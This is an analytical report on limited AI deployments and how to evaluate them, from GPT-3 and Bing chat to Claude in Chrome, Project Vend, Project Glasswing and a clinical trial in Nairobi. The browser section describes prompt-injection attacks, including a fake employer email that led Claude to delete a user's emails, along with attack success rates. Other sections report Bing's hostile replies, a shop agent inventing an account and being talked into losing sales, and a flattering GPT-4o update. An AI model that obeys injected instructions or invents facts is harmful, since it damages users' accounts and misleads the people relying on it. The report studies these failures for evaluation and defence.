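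Early access also led OpenAI to question one of its safeguards. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater risk. The pilot was a good way to test whether the limit was worth the inconvenience to ordinary customers, but it was less useful for learning how the limit affected propagandists, who were unlikely to be among the customers OpenAI had picked.

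OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and it published no breakdown by type. Advertisements for miracle cures are fairly easy to recognise, whereas competent propaganda looks like ordinary political opinion. The trial therefore showed that OpenAI had overlooked other kinds of misuse, but it could not show that influence operations were rare. OpenAI also said that it did not understand the models' net effect on jobs well, although it had seen copywriters and others become much more productive.

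### GPT-4 with vision at Be My Eyes, 2023

Be My Eyes runs an app that connects blind people and people with low vision to sighted volunteers for help with everyday tasks. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4 with vision to describe photographs taken on the user's phone. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) gives a total of more than 19,000 testers over seven months.

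The testers found that the model made basic errors with great confidence. One said it had told them about a dish that was not on the menu. Testers also reported that the model's descriptions and its reading of printed text improved during the trial. OpenAI says errors became noticeably rarer and less severe, but it gives no error rates. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the road, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could switch to a human volunteer at any point.

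A harder problem was that testers wanted to know what people looked like, including friends, relatives and themselves. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify people in photographs, and in its internal tests the model refused more than 98% of such requests. This protects strangers from being identified, but it also denies blind people information that sighted people get at a glance. After many emotional appeals from testers, OpenAI began designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone. Red teamers, who look for risks, were less likely to show OpenAI how much people would miss these descriptions.

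The trial was less suited to measuring accuracy, because many testers could not check a description against the photograph. They would learn of an error only if something later contradicted the description, as when a waiter said there was no such dish, so their reports probably understate the number of errors. Sighted reviewers could have estimated the error rate by checking a sample of photographs, with the testers' permission. OpenAI did examine a sample of requests from a separate trial with over a thousand users, but mainly to learn what they asked. Some users sought diagnoses and advice about medicines, for instance, and OpenAI used the findings to improve its tests and safeguards.

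### Bing's chat preview, 2023

Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list in February 2023. It required them to log in so that it could act against anyone who broke its rules. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes months of work on the chatbot's model, GPT-4, before the launch, including several rounds of red teaming. Microsoft also had another AI system play the user in simulated conversations, based on templates written by its experts, to measure how often the chatbot produced harmful content.

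After a week of testing in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported that users had given 71% of answers a "thumbs up", though Bloomberg (2023) gave the figure as 77%. But *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's series of posts to early users, acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some users talked to it for two hours, and Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use its search tool for entertainment.

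Journalists encountered some of the worst replies and published them. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns (a question and a reply each) and users to 50 turns a day. According to Microsoft, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and most people found what they wanted within five turns. Users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns and 60 chats a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central reported that the limits were 30 and 300 by June. Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers.

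The first limit was a sensible emergency measure, since it stopped the known failure within days and most users barely noticed it. But because Microsoft did this by ending the conversations in which the failure occurred, the result did not show whether the model itself had improved. Raising the limit in steps was a better test, because Microsoft could check whether the problem returned at each new length. The approval rating was of little help, because a service can satisfy most of its users while a small minority has an alarming experience.

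#### The earlier complaints from India

Microsoft may have had a warning before the preview. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, drew attention to a Microsoft forum post from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained about a rude Bing chatbot that had argued with them and dismissed any feedback. "Sydney" was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, and it reappeared in the February conversations.

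Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reported that the chatbot told one tester in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix or remove it, but the customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

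Microsoft said that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. The complaints therefore did not prove that the 2023 version would behave the same way, but they did give Microsoft a reason to try long, quarrelsome conversations before the preview. The testers noticed the failure and described it in public, but their reports did not reach the people who could act on them. To fix that, Microsoft needed someone who understood the product to read the complaints, and a rule about which ones to send to the engineers, rather than more testers.

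### Claude in a web browser, 2025 to 2026

An agent in a web browser can do more damage than a chatbot, because it can act on the user's accounts. Anthropic's Chrome extension lets the company's model, Claude, read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2025, announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan.

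To limit the trial, Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who did not use their computers for sensitive or safety-critical work. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy sites. Users could choose which other sites Claude could open, and by default Claude asked them before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

#### The test before the trial

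Anthropic's main concern was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. A user might ask Claude to summarise their inbox, and one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger.

Before the trial, Anthropic tested Claude on 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. It ran all the tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude can take most actions without the user's approval. In one case, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

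The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences. Anthropic then rewrote Claude's standing instructions on handling sensitive data, blocked the riskiest kinds of site and added classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. This reduced the success rate to 11.2%. In a separate test of four types of attack designed for browsers, such as malicious form fields that a person can't see, the defences reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

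Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He is right that the average matters little to an attacker, who can put the same instructions on thousands of pages and needs only some of them to work. But Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode, as Willison noted, and a user who has to approve a purchase has a chance to stop it. The figure therefore measures how well Claude and its filters resisted attack without the user's help. A trial with real people could have shown how much protection the user's approval added.

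#### What the pilot users contributed

Anthropic wanted outside users because its staff could not reproduce the range of sites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they face. It planned to use examples from the pilot to train Claude and its classifiers, and to design better permission controls. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December.

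When Anthropic announced the November expansion, it referred readers to a safety post, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, for what it had learned from the pilot. The post reports results from an automated attacker that Anthropic built and describes the work of its red team, but it does not attribute any particular discovery to a pilot user. Anthropic did say in December that it had added the feature users requested most, a connection to its programming tool Claude Code.

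Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the clearest link between real use and the safeguards. Anthropic keeps a library of prompt injections from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Real use has therefore probably improved the defences, but Anthropic does not report how many of the attacks came from monitoring real use, or whether any came from the first 1,000 users.

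Anthropic's published success rates all come from tests in which somebody deliberately attacked Claude, so they don't measure how often pilot users encountered attacks or approved harmful actions. The first 1,000 users may have encountered very few attacks, since criminals had little reason to write instructions for a tool that hardly anyone had. They were also unlikely to encounter the most harmful ones, because Anthropic had blocked Claude from banks' sites and advised against using it on sites with medical or legal information.

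#### Later versions and harder tests

Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August 2026. It had been available on all paid plans since December, so the main change in the full release was that Claude could act without approval if a classifier rated the action as safe and consistent with the user's request. Users can switch this off.

Anthropic changed its tests along with the product, so the rates in the table do not form a single trend.

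| Date and test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Claude before the new defences | 23.6% |
| August 2025: the same cases | Claude with the new defences | 11.2% |
| November 2025: an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with new safeguards | About 1% |
| August 2026: stronger attacks from professional red teamers | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
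| August 2026: the same attacks | Opus 5 without added safeguards | 3.8% |
| August 2026: the same attacks | Opus 5 with all safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026: the same attacks | Fable 5 with all safeguards | 0.3% |

The results for Opus 4.5 are a reason to be cautious about the others. Anthropic cited its progress on prompt injection as a reason for the November expansion, but warned even then that a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. When it reran its older test in 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with probes, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026), a Japanese news report. Probes scan a page or email for likely attacks before Claude acts on it. On the harder test, for which red teamers had written better attacks, about one attack in six succeeded against the same model with probes.

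The newer models are clearly more resistant, since Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 even without added safeguards. But a result of 0% only puts an upper bound on the attacks' success rate. @IT reports that the harder test has 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts reached the model and were independent, the rule of three puts that bound at about 0.2%. If the ten attempts at one scenario tend to turn out alike, the effective sample size is closer to 129, and the bound rises towards 2.3%. The red teamers also wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7, so some may fail against Opus 5 only because nobody has adapted them yet.

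Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) reported that Anthropic still acknowledged some risk in its safety guide and advised users to avoid sites with financial, medical or confidential information. That advice is harder to follow now that Anthropic promotes the Claude in Chrome extension for internal company systems, many of which hold confidential information.

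### Project Vend, 2025

A web agent usually works for one person and finishes within minutes or hours. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent whose job lasted about a month and involved many people who wanted different things. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

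The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet computer for payment. Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that it could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. The customers worked for Anthropic, so the project was closer to an internal deployment than a limited one, but the money and goods were real.

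#### Losses and confusion

Claudius lost money. The Decoder reported that employees talked it into selling novelty cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, for a small fraction of their value. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account with the payment service Venmo. The invented account was a different kind of failure from the discounts, because Claudius could have avoided it by checking its records, whereas refusing a discount meant disappointing the person asking. Developers train models like Claude to help the people they talk to, which probably made Claudius a poor negotiator.

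On 1 April, Claudius insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and it sent panicked messages to the company's security staff. The episode is hard to interpret because it happened once, to one agent, but it shows that an agent can get a basic fact about itself wrong during weeks of work, even though it would answer correctly if asked in a test. A standard evaluation that starts afresh with each task would probably have missed this.

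#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, improved the software around it and added other agents. One, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and looked after the long-term health of the business, while Claudius dealt with customers. In a project video transcribed by Learning Library, the team admitted it had misjudged how bad the agents were at noticing that something was odd. It found that agents were easier to keep in their roles if they recognised when a situation was outside their normal work.

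The project also expanded to New York and London, and San Francisco got a second machine, even though, by Anthropic's account, the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The Decoder reported that the shop's agents had been debating "eternal transcendence", but that by the end of the second phase the shop was profitable and its weeks of negative margins had largely ended.

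Anthropic introduced a stronger model, better tools and a second agent to supervise the first during the same period, so it is unclear which of them explains the recovery. To separate their effects, it could have run several shops at once with the same stock and changed one thing in each. That would have cost more, but the answer matters to any company deciding whether to buy a better model or add a supervising agent to the one it has.

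The customers also limited what the project could show. They worked at an AI company, so they were probably better than most people at talking Claudius into bad deals. But they were also colleagues who didn't seriously intend to steal, and the shop was too small to attract professional fraud. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café that serve the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the café's agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. Andon Labs itself employs the two workers the shop's agent hired, and guarantees their pay.

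### Four kinds of finding

The findings from these trials fall into four groups, and developers learned of them in different ways.

| Kind of finding | Examples | How the developer could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected uses | Chatting to Bing for entertainment; asking Be My AI about faces | Records of use and users' requests |
| Unexpected misuse | Medical spam and racist role play with GPT-3 | Monitoring and investigation of accounts |
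| Model errors under real conditions | Bing's hostile replies; Claudius's invented account | Users' complaints and checks against the facts |
| User reliance | Trusting Be My AI's description of a label | Observing what users do with an answer |

#### Unexpected uses

When people use a model in a way nobody planned, the developer has to decide whether to support that use, and improving the model may not settle the question. For example, OpenAI could have kept improving its image descriptions without deciding whether a blind person should be able to ask about a stranger's face. That decision also affects people outside the trial, such as the stranger, who has not consented.

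A new use can also expose an error. People who talked to Bing for company saw its hostile replies, while those who used it as a search engine rarely did, because they asked a few questions and left. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns to prevent such replies. For a while, this also stopped people from using Bing for company, which many had enjoyed, though fewer of them had seen the hostile replies.

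#### Unexpected misuse

Only the GPT-3 trial produced a substantial list of misuse that the developer had not predicted. It lasted much longer than the others, and OpenAI gradually let in more people, so it was more likely to admit someone with bad intentions. The Be My Eyes testers had little reason to abuse a tool they depended on. Anthropic asked for trusted users in its browser pilot and worried instead about third parties who wrote the pages and emails that Claude read.

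The employees who bargained with Claudius meant no harm, and haggling with a shopkeeper is hardly misuse, but a fraudster could exploit the same weakness. Developers would benefit from recording such playful manipulation as a security finding, because friendly users may reveal a weakness months before a hostile user has reason to look for it.

#### Model errors under real conditions

The trials mostly found errors. Once Microsoft knew about the errors in long conversations, it could run hundreds of such conversations with each new version and rely on outside users mainly to find new errors.

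Users complain about a hostile chatbot but may enjoy one that agrees with everything they say. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

#### User reliance

The trials revealed least about whether people trust a model too much. Neither Be My Eyes nor OpenAI published figures on how many people ignored the warnings about prescriptions and allergens.

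Reliance also matters for the browser extension. For the first year, Anthropic's protections included asking users to approve risky actions, which works only if users read what they are approving. People may stop reading after they have approved many harmless actions. Anthropic could have measured this during the pilot by occasionally asking volunteers to approve a harmless action they had not requested and counting how many noticed. If most missed it, replacing user approval with a classifier would have reduced safety very little; otherwise, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep asking.

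## Measuring effects on organisations and society

A developer can check whether a model has invented a legal citation by looking it up. But if a law firm wins more cases after it starts using the model, the developer can't tell from the firm's records whether the model helped, because the firm might have won those cases anyway. Researchers deal with this by finding a comparison group of similar people or organisations that don't have the model.

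Suppose some insurance offices get a model and their complaints fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 claims in three months. If complaints in similar offices without the model fall from 30 to 27, perhaps because of a clearer claim form, the model probably accounts for a fall of about 3, not 6. Limited deployments rarely have such a comparison group. Developers tend to admit their keenest or most important customers, who differ from everyone else in other ways.

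Effects on organisations also take time to appear. An office may need months to work out which tasks to hand over to a model, and it may not change its hiring until the next budget.

A trial can also affect people outside it, which researchers call spillover. Suppose ten consultancies get a model, and each wins five clients from a different rival without it. The trial firms have each gained five clients and the rivals have each lost five, so comparing the two groups suggests that the model is worth ten clients per firm. But the total number of clients hasn't changed, and giving every firm the model might gain them nothing.

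### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the limited deployment with the best public record of outside effects. Its main purpose was to give defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft would use the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

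On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 partners, in over 15 countries, to the programme's existing 50 or so. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes new members from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

In August Anthropic began offering some of the benefits without direct access to the model. A company could use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan its code and suggest a patch, but could not ask it to write an attack. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a permanent access programme.

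#### What the partners found

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure that websites depend on, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

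Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities its partners had fixed or outsiders had confirmed. It had a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers. But this means that most of the evidence for the figure comes from Anthropic and from companies it had chosen and supplied with credits. The Mozilla example is more informative because the vulnerabilities were real enough to fix, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

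Some effects were visible from outside the organisations. According to Anthropic, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing.

#### Anthropic's own scans

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May the model had identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. These were in addition to the partners' 10,000.

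Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those checked, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. The model was therefore fairly good at finding real bugs but much less reliable at judging how serious they were.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and predicted nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The estimate is fair if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. They may not, because Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious for review first.

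#### From discovery to repair

Anthropic concluded in May that progress in software security now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch vulnerabilities, since finding them had become easy. By its estimate, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

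The table tracks the open-source findings of all severities. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
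| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a vulnerability becomes public, some had probably patched bugs without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first explanation can't account for the November figures, which came more than five months later. Even if all 629 patches had fixed bugs reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates.

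Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November. Only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through an outside review, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly. Some of the confirmed findings were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to report many others.

Companies that fix their own code seem to patch vulnerabilities faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool that then used a weaker public model, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They had staff to do the work and didn't need to persuade a volunteer that a bug was real.

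In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up and leaves the checking to them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that professional testers had assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report and 11 real but already known or duplicated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. The scanner suits teams like his that can keep up with the reports, and Anthropic says it is meant for such teams. But it doesn't reduce the total work of checking, and projects without spare staff gain little from it.

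#### VulnCheck's assessment

The most detailed outside assessment comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic in public records, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Garrity found that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were marked "fixed", 15 more than in September, and called the numbers damning.

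He is right that repair has lagged far behind discovery, and it helps that he kept his own list instead of relying on Anthropic's. But some of his comparisons are too harsh. He compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, though Anthropic had never sent most of those candidates to a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, almost three times his count, and it is unclear why his list has so few. The 0.5% figure counts a flaw in an obscure plug-in the same as one in Linux, and it probably leaves out most of what the partners found in their own products.

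Garrity also takes more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people found the same bugs while Anthropic's reports waited, but these entries aren't evidence of that. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The sudden rise in November mostly reflects a clean-up of Anthropic's records. Other researchers may well have found some of the same bugs, but the ledger's duplicate count doesn't measure this.

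He also questioned how the share of findings confirmed as real could rise to 94.2% despite so many duplicates and withdrawals. Anthropic's definitions partly explain this, because the share includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will never fix. It therefore measures how often the reported bugs exist, and a maintainer could reasonably regard many of the "true positives" as a waste of time.

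The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how far the two standards can differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. This is one project, and serious bugs may be unusually hard to find in it. Even so, a developer that wants to measure its usefulness to maintainers should ask them, because Anthropic's outside reviewers can't know which bugs matter to each project.

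#### What the programme shows about attackers

Anthropic wanted to prevent attacks, but its programme measured vulnerabilities. The programme was designed to exclude attackers, so Anthropic could not observe what they would have done with Mythos Preview or how many attacks the patches prevented. Unauthorised users did, however, gain access to the model.

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed the worst flaws in time, or because attackers exploited some without anyone noticing. Nobody can use it to show that the programme succeeded, or that it was unnecessary, without knowing how many attacks would have happened otherwise.

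Anthropic's own staff can stand in for attackers to some extent. In a test described by the Atlantic Council, Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, so its release creates a risk for organisations that are slow to install it. The dashboard counts a vulnerability as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, which may be long before a hospital installs it.

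This risk falls largely on organisations outside the programme. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) quoted a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, that patches and AI-discovered vulnerabilities would probably overwhelm security teams in the near term. A full evaluation of Glasswing would have to include these teams' extra work and any attacks on organisations that fell behind on patching. It would also have to count the benefits to people outside the programme, since a fix in Linux protects everyone who installs it.

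Even the effect on maintainers is hard to isolate, because their workload was already changing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the launch, quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, as saying that AI-written reports had changed from obvious rubbish to real findings about a month earlier. Stenberg was already spending hours a day on such reports. If researchers compared the months before April with the months after, they would attribute to Glasswing some of the work that came from other people using other models.

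### Randomised and stepped introduction

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model. With enough participants, the groups with and without it should be alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the model. If people work closely together, researchers can randomly assign whole teams or offices, which reduces spillover between colleagues who have the model and those who don't. They need more participants for this, because people in the same team or office tend to have similar results.

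A developer that wants everyone to have the model eventually can introduce it in steps and draw lots for the order. Suppose 40 hospitals take part and ten get the model each month. In the second month, researchers can compare the 20 hospitals that have it with the 20 still waiting. Both groups face the same flu season and the same new regulations, so these don't distort the result as they would in a comparison of one month with the next. But by the fourth month all 40 hospitals have the model, which leaves none for comparison. Researchers using this design couldn't detect an effect that takes six months to appear, even if they kept collecting data for years.

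Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, report an expert's suggestion that companies work with academics to learn from phased releases in this way. This would take little extra effort, since companies often can't give everyone a new product at once anyway. But the order of release must not depend on who is likely to benefit. If a company starts with security firms and then moves to paying customers, the two groups will already have differed before the release.

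Glasswing's later partners would also have been a poor comparison for its earlier ones, because the first 50 were mostly technology companies and the next 150 included water and power suppliers. Anthropic could have set up a better comparison with its open-source scans by ranking the projects by importance and drawing lots for the order among equally important ones. It could then have counted how many serious bugs other people reported in scanned and unscanned projects. The most critical projects would still have gone first, and the lottery would not have added to the delay the queue already caused.

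### The Penda Health study

In early 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, introduced a tool called AI Consult in a randomised study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The study shows how much a randomised introduction can measure and how much work it takes. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already public, so the study tested a new use for an existing model and did not inform a decision about releasing one.

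AI Consult ran in the background while a clinician filled in a patient's record. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician had to read a red alert but could overrule it. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

In each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the tool. After some left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The study ran for eleven weeks from 30 January, with the first month set aside for learning the tool. The two groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits, a total of 39,579, though the paper's summary gives 39,849.

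A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The tool reduced errors, but most remained. Diagnostic errors fell by 16%, or one fewer in every 18.1 visits, which is a drop of about 5.5 percentage points. Clinicians without the tool must therefore have made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors.

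#### What the difference measures

The doctors could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompted clinicians to complete their records, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. This probably matters most for the history, where the reduction was largest, and less for treatment, where the doctors could see which medicine the clinician had prescribed.

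The study also measured the combined effect of the software and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious warnings unresolved than those without it. (Penda could compare the groups because the tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access.) The gap grew after Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. A clinic that installs AI Consult without this effort would probably see a smaller benefit, and a four-week trial might have found almost none.

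At Penda, staff who watched clinicians at work also noticed that simultaneous requests had slowed the tool, so its answers came too late to help. Testing before the launch had not revealed this problem. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

#### What happened to patients

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a percentage point, the researchers would have needed replies from about 24,000 patients in each group, but they had fewer than 8,000. This estimate assumes that outcomes among each clinician's patients were uncorrelated; if they were correlated, the study would have needed even more patients.

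Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had directly harmed a patient. The study is good evidence that AI Consult reduced errors in clinical records and moderate evidence that it improved decisions. It does not show whether patients recovered better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable, preferably with longer follow-up.

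The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors' ratings showed 13%. A developer that relied on automated ratings to save money might have overstated the benefit.

### Problems in uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, as Penda's did. Paskov and her co-authors approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 who had run such studies. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own studies. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants.

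#### Changing models

A provider can update a hosted model or its filters during a trial without telling the researchers, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. One expert described a model that began refusing more requests partway through their team's work, when the earlier version was no longer available. If all participants get an update at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some get it earlier than others, the comparison may be misleading.

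A developer can solve this more easily than an outside researcher can, because it can keep one version available until the study ends. In a limited deployment, however, keeping one version unchanged conflicts with fixing problems as they appear. Penda compromised by making its final changes to the tool during the learning month and taking its main measurements afterwards.

#### Shifting baselines

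A study whose comparison group has no AI measures the benefit of having AI. If the comparison group has last year's model, the study measures only what the new model adds. Penda's comparison group had no AI, so a clinic can't learn from its results whether to replace GPT-4o with a newer model.

Developers deciding whether to release a model often care most about what it adds to what is already available. One interviewee compared relying on this to boiling a frog, because small gains can add up to a large total, as they did with the successive sizes of GPT-2. Comparing every model with the same baseline, such as skilled people using an ordinary search engine, would show the total, although people who still work that way become harder to find.

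#### Differing skill

A novice may get little help from a model at first but a great deal after six months' practice. A short trial with beginners can therefore underestimate both the benefits and the dangers. Researchers can train participants first, or measure their skill and report results separately for each level.

Skill is a particular problem in studies of misuse, because researchers can't recruit real attackers. They use students or professionals instead, whose motives also differ. They also have to restrict participants to a few methods of attack, so a model that doesn't help with those may still help with others. Anthropic could have learned something from such a study about what Mythos Preview adds to an attacker's abilities, which it could not learn from Glasswing, but the study would not have predicted how many people would attack.

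#### Contamination

Participants in the comparison group may use AI anyway. One interviewee expected cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where people usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If a quarter of the comparison group uses the model and is affected as much as the group given access, the measured effect will be three-quarters of the true one. The study would then understate both the model's benefits and its harms.

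Benefits can also spread without cheating, when participants swap advice. Penda's two groups worked side by side, so clinicians with AI Consult may have passed on what they learned from it to colleagues without it. That would make the tool's true effect larger than the measured one. Randomising whole clinics instead would have reduced this spillover, but Penda would have had only 15 clinics to compare.

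The interviewees suggested blocking AI sites on participants' computers, keeping the groups apart and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty. These measures work best in short, artificial studies, because people have more chances to share the model or find another when a study is longer and more realistic.

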